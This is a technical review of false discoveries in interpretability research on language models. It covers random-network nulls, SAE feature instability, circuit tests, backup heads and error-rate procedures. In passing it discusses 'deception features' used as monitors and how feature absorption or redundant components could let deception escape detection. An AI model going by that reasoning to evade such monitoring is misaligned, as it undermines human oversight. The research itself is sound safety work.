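In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, for a response to the photographs, using a p-value threshold of 0.001. Chance alone should produce about eight responses, and they found 16, several of them clustered inside the salmon's brain cavity. Corrections for the FDR and the FWER removed all 16. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* uses this result to argue for such corrections. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so without correction at least one false positive is almost certain.

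The dead salmon was a good test because any brain response detected in it had to be a false positive. A computational null applies the same test to a neural network. The researcher builds a system that lacks the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights, and reruns the whole analysis on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this with BERT, an older language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

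### Four kinds of failure

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

1. Estimation error: the finding depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests.
2. Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for example because no small circuit reproduces the behaviour.
3. Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
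4. A mismatch between measurement and claim: a probe can read sentiment from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network computes sentiment.

Correcting for multiple testing fixes only part of the first mismatch. It would rule out the random network's weak correlations, but not the probe's accuracy, which isn't due to chance. Words such as "terrible" predict sentiment, and random layers pass on enough information about the words for a probe to predict it too. Comparing the trained network with a random one reveals this mismatch.

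Neither remedy deals with non-identifiability. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Each component reproduces every output when the other is switched off, so the circuits "A", "B" and "A and B" are all perfectly faithful. More prompts can't help because this example has no noise, and preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

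Further interventions show which explanation is correct. If the researcher feeds in 0 and sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit "B" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit "A" in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit.

### Features in random networks

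Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. To score each feature, they had a language model describe what activates it, then try to use that description to tell real activations from false ones. Features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. When they replaced each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the input) with fresh noise, scores fell almost to chance.

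In trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe, which probably explains the similar scores. Another quoted a 2023 check by Anthropic, in which an SAE trained on a random one-layer model had many single-token features, but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn something from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

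Other measurements separate trained from random networks better than description scores do. *SAEBench* (2025) found only slightly higher description scores for a trained Pythia-1B than for a random one, but the trained model's SAE features were much better at identifying labelled concepts. Part of that gap comes from the networks rather than the SAEs, since a probe on the raw activations was 94% accurate in the trained model and 84% in the random one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores in a random GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different starting point. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in raw activations, without an SAE. Of 175 features, none reached the paper's cutoff in random versions of two models, and 11 did in a random version of a third.

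Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. In one of the three versions, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start, so that version was only partly random. Even so, high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. In artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

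### What each comparison rules out

*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), a study of networks modelled on brain wiring, notes that a null tests only the properties it randomises. Researchers therefore need to choose a null that suits their claim.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and prompts | The text and architecture alone produce the finding |
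| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the embeddings | The finding was already in the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | The other layers | Training in that block made no difference |
| Rotated activations | Distances between activations | Any set of axes would do as well as the neurons |
| Shuffled labels | Network and activations | The activations match the labels by chance |
| Random circuits of equal size | Network and circuit size | Any circuit of that size would do as well |
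| A stated minimum effect | Everything | The effect is too small to matter |

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared trained networks with 100 randomised ones on three probing tasks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names, and the random versions of the model kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training the layers had added information about location,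 though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Some null comparisons can't test certain claims. Rotating the activations doesn't change a linear probe's accuracy, because the probe can learn the rotated directions just as easily. A probe trained on the randomly initialized BERT would still beat a shuffled-label baseline, because that model's activations do carry information about sentiment.

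Random weights are also a poor null for a circuit. A random network can't do the task, so its preference for "are" over "is" hardly depends on the prompt, and patching a component hardly changes it. Almost any active component of the trained network could have a larger effect. Random circuits inside the trained network are a better comparison, but they are still easy to beat. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, reports a gap in faithfulness of 86% to 94% between discovered and random circuits in four models.

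Beating random sets of edges of the same size is little evidence that each edge in a discovered circuit matters. If 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges matter for a task, a random set of 100 contains none of them about 73% of the time. A discovered circuit with 20 useful edges and 80 useless ones would therefore usually beat a random set easily.

Discovered circuits should also be compared with random circuits of the same size. At equal sizes, Mahale's discovered circuits agreed with one another more often than random ones did. When all sizes were pooled, the result reversed. Random circuits then led to conflicting statements about the model 68% of the time, less often than discovered circuits did, because every random circuit with more than 1,000 edges touches all 156 components and so produces the same statement.

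### An effect of exactly zero

With enough prompts, almost any active component will pass a test against zero, because its true effect is rarely exactly zero. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about brain scans, that a response of exactly zero is unlikely in any grey matter.

Suppose a component's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. The table shows how many prompts are needed for a 50% chance that the effect is significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

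| True average effect | Null: exactly zero | Null: 0.1 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 120 |
| 0.02 | 3,000 | never |
| 0.002 | 300,000 | never |

With 300,000 prompts, significance in a test against zero isn't enough to separate the first component from the third. To separate them, the researcher can test whether each effect exceeds a minimum, but has to choose that minimum before seeing the results and explain why it matters. For example, if the outcome is the difference in log probability between "are" and "is", an effect of 0.1 moves an even split between the two words to 52.5% against 47.5%.

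### Twenty random networks and a million tests

To get a p-value from a computational null, the researcher repeats the analysis on B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the real network is no different from the B random ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1 / (B + 1). Without the added 1, the p-value can be zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compared one way of grouping 2,000 examples with ten random groupings. None of the ten scored as high, and the paper reports a probability of 0.00, whereas the formula gives 1/11, or about 0.09.

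With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is small enough for a single test at the 5% level but too large for a million separate tests. A Bonferroni correction would require about 20 million random networks. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would yield no discoveries unless at least 952,381 of the million components reached the minimum p-value.

For SAE features, the researcher also has to train a new SAE on every random network, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours per SAE on one processor. And feature number 5,000 in one SAE has no counterpart in the next to compare it with.

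### Taking the maximum

One remedy is to use only the highest score from each random network:

1. Score all the components of each of the 20 random networks, and record the highest score in each.
2. Use the largest of those 20 maxima as the cutoff.
3. Report every component of the real network that scores above it.

If the real network is no different from the random ones, the chance that any of its components passes is at most 1/21. This controls the FWER at 4.8% without matching components between networks. It also allows for correlation between components, because their scores are correlated in the random runs too. If a million scores were independent and normally distributed, the cutoff would typically be about 5.4 standard deviations, close to Bonferroni's. If the components fell into 1,000 groups with identical scores, the cutoff would typically be about 4.0.

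The guarantee is weaker when the real network does contain a mechanism. It then covers the other components only if they score as they would in a random network, and training changes the size of activations and gradients everywhere. If useless components vary twice as much in the trained network, a cutoff of 5.4 is only 2.7 of their own standard deviations, and about 3,500 of a million would pass.

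Randomly flipping the signs of the measured effects avoids this problem because it keeps the trained network. The researcher flips the signs of all components' effects on a given prompt pair together, which preserves their correlations, and can repeat this thousands of times without running the model again. But the test only rules out chance as an explanation, and it assumes that the effects of irrelevant components are symmetric around zero.

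### Pooling the scores

The other remedy is to pool the scores of all components in all the random networks into one reference set. Twenty networks with a million components each give 20 million null scores, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00000005, just low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction. The pooled scores also give an estimate of the FDR. If 400 components of the real network pass a cutoff, and an average of 30 pass in each random network, about 7.5% of the 400 are probably false discoveries.

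Pooling requires the same similarity between trained and random networks, and it also assumes that all useless components have the same score distribution. Suppose 1% of components are noisy, with a standard deviation of 3, and the rest are quiet, with a standard deviation of 1. For a pooled p-value of 0.00001, the cutoff is about 9.3. Useless noisy components pass it 100 times too often, and a quiet component must score 9.3 of its own standard deviations above zero instead of 4.3. The total number of false positives is about right, but nearly all of them are noisy components, and many real mechanisms among the quiet components go undetected. Pooling separately within each layer, or among features that are active about equally often, reduces the problem. The 20 million scores are also less informative than they seem, because scores from the same network are correlated.

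### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised what appear to be the first formal tests of whether a circuit is what researchers say it is. They applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

1. Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points.
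2. Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
3. Minimality: the circuit should have no unnecessary edges. To test an edge, the researchers compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing random edges that they have added to the circuit.

Two of the circuits came from models that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuits were already known. Both passed every test. The other four came from trained models. Two were in GPT-2 small, and two were in much smaller models, where one circuit continued repeated text (induction) and the other completed Python documentation.

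| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | passes (p = 0.67) | passes |
| Indirect object | 24% | fails (p = 0.01) | fails |
| Greater than | 7% | fails (p < 0.001) | fails |
| Python documentation | 10% | fails (p = 0.01) | unclear |

All four failed the equivalence test. The last entry is unclear because that circuit passes in the main results but fails in an appendix, where fewer than half of its edges are significant.

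The minimality results are the most relevant to false discoveries. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either circuit less faithful. Some of those edges may be backups for others, but many are probably unnecessary. This supports Syed and colleagues' warning that agreement with published circuits is a noisy test of an automated search.

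The circuits did much better against random circuits. The two in GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Comparing a circuit with larger random circuits is a harder test than comparing it with random circuits of equal size, so luck is unlikely to explain the circuits' faithfulness.

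The strict tests assume that the circuit is ideal unless there is evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. The induction circuit passed the independence test on only 40 sequences of text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real departure from equivalence or independence. The Bonferroni correction also makes passing easier, because it requires stronger evidence before calling an edge unnecessary. To limit false discoveries, a test would have to assume that each edge is useless and keep only those whose removal clearly matters more than removing a random edge.

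## What happens when components overlap or back each other up?

Removing an edge may leave the output unchanged either because the edge is useless or because another edge performs the same function. Removing one edge at a time doesn't distinguish these cases. Such overlap is common in language models, and it often causes searches to miss real components. It also makes discoveries hard to count, because several may be copies or parts of one mechanism.

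### The hydra effect

A well-known example of backup occurs in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, where three attention heads, called name movers, write the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

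In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They disabled one layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. When the layer was near the middle, later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the predicted word's score. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late layers of neurons that normally lower the leading word's score and now lowered it less. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and would have been an obvious cause of this behaviour.

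Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models on ordinary text. The models' self-repair was partial and erratic, and on some tokens it exceeded the original loss. Perhaps 30% of it involved no backup from other components. Before computing its output, a model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks them, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left. If the correct word has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the division amplifies the rest by 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. Removing the head therefore appears to lower the score by only 0.31.

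Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that when a model seems to repair itself, the usual reason is that components already opposing the signal now oppose it less. They gave four models a true-or-false task and weakened the signal in one or two important neurons step by step. Of 81 downstream components, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on would contribute nothing new until the signal was weak enough, and then jump. Of those 68, 52 offset part of the signal whenever it was present, so weakening the signal also weakened the offset. The study covers only one simple task and components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both backup and reduced opposition in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, backup heads contributed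 more and heads that suppress copying suppressed less.

An offsetting component often has a negative effect in the intact model, so a search that ignores the sign of an effect can find it. Searching the intact model would miss a fully dormant backup, because it has no effect until something else fails.

### Two small cases

Suppose features A and B are both on (1) for the original prompt and both off (0) for the altered one. If either feature is enough, the outcome is A + B, capped at 1. If both are needed, it is A + B − 1, but never below 0.

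| Features on | Either-or | Both-needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Switching both features off lowers the outcome by 1 in either case. The usual methods give each feature these scores:

| Method | Either-or | Both-needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the original run | 0 | 1 |
| Restore one feature in the altered run | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient on the original prompt | 0 | 1 |
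| Gradient on the altered prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Average gradient as both features change together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removal misses both features when either one is enough, and restoration misses both when both are needed. More prompts can't help, because the missed effects are exactly zero. When either method finds the features, it gives each a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the real total. Gradients taken at one end of the path make the same errors as the intervention that starts there. Averaging the gradient along the path gives the right total but can't tell the two cases apart, and it works only if both features change together. If A changes while B stays on, the average gradient gives the same scores as removal.

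ACDC makes a different error because it leaves a component out once it finds that removing it does no harm. In the either-or case, it drops whichever feature it tests first and keeps the other. Runs that test the two features in opposite orders therefore return different circuits, though both circuits are perfectly faithful.

### Combining removal and restoration

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between the two interventions to tell the cases apart:

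1. Search by removal and keep a fixed number of edges.
2. Search by restoration and keep the same number.
3. Label edges found only by removal as both-needed, edges found only by restoration as either-or, and edges found by both as additive, meaning that each contributes separately.

This takes at most twice as much computation as an ordinary search. In GPT-2 small, one pair of edges labelled either-or had an effect of 0.28 on the output probabilities (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) with both edges in place, 0.27 with one, and zero with neither. A pair labelled both-needed had an effect of 0.50 with both edges, at most 0.04 with one, and zero with neither.

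The combined search also found more of the model's backup components. After Chen and colleagues deleted 100-edge circuits found by ordinary edge attribution patching, the model still solved the indirect-object task 74% of the time, compared with 51% after they deleted circuits found by the combined version. Combined circuits also varied less between runs, which suggests that either-or pairs cause some of the instability in circuit searches.

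The labels are less reliable than the circuits. An additive edge near the cutoff can pass one search and fail the other by chance, and so get the wrong label. The method also mislabels a pair as additive if it works only when exactly one of the two is on, because removal and restoration both detect such a pair.

### Dormant backups

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), the either-or case is an example of overdetermination, as when two rocks hit a bottle at once and either would have broken it. If one rock hits first, it preempts the other. Backup heads are a case of preemption because they do little while the main heads work. Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, because when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up. Chen and colleagues' either-or pair looks like an example, though in a small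 model.

Restoration does not reliably find a dormant backup. It copies the backup's activation from the original run, in which the backup was doing nothing useful. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their method therefore starts by disabling something:

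1. Remove each candidate from the intact model and measure the effect.
2. Remove a group of components already known to matter.
3. Remove each candidate again, with that group still missing.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

With the three name movers as the known group, this method ranked a real backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best attribution score from the intact model did so 67% of the time, and integrated gradients did so 58% of the time. Removing other trios of heads did similar damage but did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

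A good ranking can still produce a poor list of discoveries. Only eight of the 141 candidate heads were backups, and the average precision was 0.56, meaning that, averaged over the eight backups, only 56% of the heads ranked at or above each one were backups. On a wider set of mechanisms, the ranking agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

The known heads don't explain all the overlap either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that four of GPT-2's backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by removal. Removing the name movers barely changed the effect of three of these heads, so those three were not standing in for the name movers. Another head scored 0.05 by removal and about 0.12 by restoration, but 0.31 once the name movers were gone.

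A researcher who doesn't know any of the main components can test pairs instead. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. The stricter Bonferroni threshold would less than double the number of prompts needed, but at a thousand passes a second, testing every pair on just one prompt would take about 16 years. This would still miss groups of three interchangeable features.

### Chains across layers

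Components in different layers can also overlap because one feeds the other. Suppose feature A switches on feature B, and only B directly affects the outcome, raising it by 1. Removing A, B or both lowers the outcome by 1, so testing them separately yields two discoveries with a total effect of 2, although there is one pathway with an effect of 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-2 small. They tested 36 pairs of heads, in which the earlier head detects repeated names or tracks position and the later head uses this information. In every pair, each head mattered less once the other was removed.

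In other chains, the early links seem to have no effect. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, component A in a network can change B, and B can change the output, while A has no overall effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels B's effect. A search that scores every component by its effect on the output then misses A.

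Mueller showed what such a search can leave out by revisiting a circuit that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia-70M. The circuit continues numbered lists, and one of its features, which promotes the next item in a sequence, had no inputs from other features. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for number sequences, to features for increasing sequences. The new search also returned features for citations in square brackets, which may reflect the sample of text more than the mechanism. Keeping every local link would make the graph unreadable and add many more tests, so Mueller recommends keeping some of the links and checking them on different kinds of text.

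### One concept, several features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also add overlap, because a larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose a feature for deception has an average effect of 0.3 across all prompts, and a larger SAE replaces it with ten features, each active on a different tenth of the prompts. Each of the ten has an average effect of 0.03, so a cutoff of 0.1 excludes them all.

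A feature can also absorb part of another. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake", with perpendicular directions of length 1. On "snake", both should be active with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. But if the "snake" direction tilts halfway towards the S direction, that feature alone can give the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the tilt. The S feature is then inactive on "snake", and removing it has no effect on that word even if the model is using the first letter. A deception feature that was inactive on some cases of deception in this way would be an unreliable monitor.

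Retraining the SAE may produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Only 30% of features were shared across seeds. SAEs with a TopK rule depended more on the seed than an older type did.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a higher figure for GPT-2. The researchers trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each and counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction within about 46 degrees of it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

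Masking the unstable features had far less effect on the model's predictions than masking stable ones, even after allowing for how often the features were active. Many unstable features responded to punctuation or word fragments. Together, however, they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they weren't just noise. Each SAE divided that region up differently.

A p-value for a feature applies only to the SAE it was found in, so it can't show that another SAE would contain the feature. Anyone who claims to have found "the deception feature" should train a few more SAEs and report how often it reappears. The GPT-2 researchers also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often, with little loss in reconstruction. But unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Keeping only stable features might therefore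 discard those for rare behaviours, which often matter most for safety. If a feature doesn't reappear, the researcher can still test the region it belongs to.

### Neurons or features?

Neurons avoid the seed problem because everyone studying a given model has the same list of them. Recent evidence has also weakened the usual objection to neurons, which is that they mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

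Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or 28,672 candidates if each sign counts separately, while Paulo and Belrose's SAEs have 131,000 features. With a Bonferroni correction, reaching the same power takes only about 10% fewer prompts when searching one layer's neurons than when searching the SAE features.

The amount of overlap varies by task. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, a single neuron in Llama 3 8B accounted for 53% of the model's preference for the right answer, and pairs of neurons accounted for 54% to 57% in three other models. But for verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of a small model's performance. Even if each neuron has only one job, many neurons may share the same job, and each one's effect may then be too small to detect.

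### Testing and reporting groups

Removing a whole group of components at once reveals an either-or mechanism, as long as the group contains all the substitutes. It can't show which members matter. Marks and colleagues, for example, switched off 55 features together, and that test can't show which of the 55 were responsible. The result also depends on what else has been removed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all the heads outside GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the preference for the correct name fell by 1.44 with the circuit intact, but rose by 1.08 with the circuit also removed. Removing all 144 heads therefore did less damage than removing only the 26 in the circuit.

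Clusters of similar features are more practical groups. Grouping features with similar directions should reunite many that an SAE has split, and each cluster needs only one test. Substitutes can have different directions, but they may be active on the same inputs, so co-activation is another way to group them. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, co-activation identified the backup heads almost as well as their own method (93% against 94%), although removing the heads it selected reproduced the effect of removing the real backups less accurately. Researchers have to form the clusters without looking at the effects or test them on separate prompts. A significant result supports only the claim that something in the cluster matters.

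When the data don't support choosing one component over another, the researcher can report the whole interchangeable set, as geneticists do with credible sets. If either of two components, A or B, can produce a behavior alone, the report would give the effects of removing A, removing B and removing both, because someone who suppresses only A to prevent deception would leave B able to produce it.

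Showing that the set is complete is harder. The researcher can remove the whole set, search for components that have become important, add them to the set, and repeat until nothing new appears. Each round is another search through all the remaining components, so it needs its own multiple-testing correction and new prompts to confirm what it finds.

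## Which procedures with a guaranteed error rate have been tried on AI models?

A search that runs in rounds needs an error rate that covers all the rounds together, but few interpretability studies provide one even for a single round. Researchers have so far tried procedures that control the FDR among SAE features, the stability of a circuit, the accuracy of one measured effect, and the FDR among an AI agent's claims about another model's behaviour. None of these procedures limits false discoveries in a causal search over all of a model's components.

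### Knockoffs for SAE features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features of Pythia-70M that carry information about whether a film review is positive. The method uses knockoffs, the artificial copies that serve as controls for real variables:

1. Record 32,768 SAE features in one layer on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each with a positive or negative label.
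2. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation.
3. Build a knockoff of each one, treating the features as normally distributed.
4. Fit one penalised regression that predicts the label from the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs.
5. Score each feature by the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's, and apply the knockoff+ rule at a target FDR of 10%.

The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. Under Knockoff+, this cutoff is allowed only if at most 11 features scored −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would raise it to 10.1%.

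The 10% is guaranteed only if a useless feature and its knockoff are interchangeable. Here they are not, because SAE features are zero most of the time. One of the highest-scoring features was active on 5% of the sentences, while a normally distributed copy of it is non-zero on every sentence. A useless feature may therefore not have an even chance of beating its copy. The copies do match the averages and correlations, so the error may be small. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the analysis many times would test this with little compute. Shuffling makes every feature useless, so the procedure should return an empty list at least 90% of the time.

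Keeping only the 512 most active features doesn't bias the test, because that step ignores the labels. But it leaves 98% of the features untested, and rare features are the most likely to be dropped. It also changes what counts as a true discovery. A feature counts if it helps predict the label once the other 511 are known, so one that only follows an informative feature also counts if the informative feature is among the 32,256 that Enkhbayar dropped.

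Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious. This doesn't follow, because knockoff+ limits false positives but not misses. Useless features should split about evenly between positive and negative scores, and only 180 of the 512 scores were not positive. This suggests that at most about 360 features (70%) are useless, and fewer if some informative ones also scored below zero. Enkhbayar also reads the most negative scores as a sign of misleading features, but a useless feature gets a negative score half the time.

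The other evidence for a clean separation is that the selected features' scores were, on average, 5.4 times the typical size of the other scores. Part of this difference arises simply because the features were selected by their scores. Even if the scores were pure noise, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2.

The most important limit for safety work is that the outcome was a human label, not anything Pythia-70M did. A feature can carry information about sentiment that the model never uses, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance. Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Their importance test, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, selected 39 features. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from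 34.9% to 40.3%. They picked this example after seeing the results, but it is consistent with the large gap they found between association and effect across four models.

### Certified stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small edits to the data won't change which components a search selects. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each example at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
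2. Run the search on the remaining examples and note which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Include a component if it appears in more than 95% of runs, with an allowance for the limited number of runs. Exclude it if it is missing from more than 95%. Otherwise, abstain.

With deletion probability p and vote threshold τ, the guarantee covers up to r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

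r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

If someone edits r examples, a run deletes all of them with probability pʳ, and then the edits can't affect that run. So the edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one edit can lower a share of 95% to 55%, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 31%.

The default setting for image models therefore protects against a change to only one image. Even then, a component keeps its majority but can lose its certificate, because a component whose share of the votes fell to 55% would miss the 95% threshold. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits on larger datasets. At the same vote threshold, this requires deleting each example with 99% probability, so each run uses about one example in a hundred.

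The certified circuits were smaller and often worked better. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they identified 95% of images correctly with the rest of the network switched off, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits about twice their size. In GPT-2 small, both kinds got every answer right on three tasks, but the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer edges. The language results may be somewhat inflated because Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best setting.

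Voting also removes some chance findings. If a search keeps every component whose average effect exceeds a fixed cutoff, a component passes in 95% of these subsamples only if its average over the full data is about two standard errors beyond the cutoff. Take the earlier example of a million useless components, with a cutoff of 0.1 and effects that vary with a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Prompt pairs | Useless components past the cutoff | Past the 95% vote |
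|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 317,000 | about 2,600 |
| 100 | about 45,500 | about 60 |

This is a large improvement, but the number of false findings still depends on the cutoff and the sample size, and the certificate is the same in both rows. Voting also doesn't remove bias, so the procedure certifies components that attribution patching consistently overestimates.

### Effects that survive repeated looks

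Researchers often watch a result as it comes in and stop once it looks convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for that. If a researcher checks the result at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one of the confidence intervals misses the true value is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* replaces the interval with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the tests, giving the nth test a share of 6 × 5% / (π²n²). The shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the series runs. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after 2,000 tests is the average plus or minus 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval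 that is computed only once.

A second version is much tighter when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. A score of x multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(x − m)

where λ is the bet, which the gambler sets before seeing x. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval consists of every m at which the gambler still has less than $20.

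The paper tries both versions on GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects. The score is the share of the model's original preference for the correct name that returns when the researcher restores the circuit's heads in an altered run. These are the results with betting:

| Circuit | Average score | Tests to establish at least 0.90 | Tests to establish at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
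| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The simple version needed 1,875 tests to show that the 13-head circuit scores at least 0.90. But three heads score nearly as high as thirteen, so this result is little evidence that each head in the larger circuit matters.

The guarantee also holds if the researcher runs more tests of the kinds they suspect will fail, as long as those tests get less weight in the average. Suppose one kind of test makes up 10% of the intended mix. If the researcher draws 30% of tests from that kind alone and the rest from the intended mix, that kind makes up 37% of the total. Each test of that kind then gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.37 = 0.27, and every other test gets 0.90 / 0.63 = 1.43.

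Steering increased the number of tests needed in the paper's direct comparison, which used simplified versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Showing that one version agreed with the original less than 70% of the time took a median of 118 tests with steering, compared with 88 without. Showing that another agreed at least 90% of the time took 3,800 tests with steering, compared with 1,217 without.

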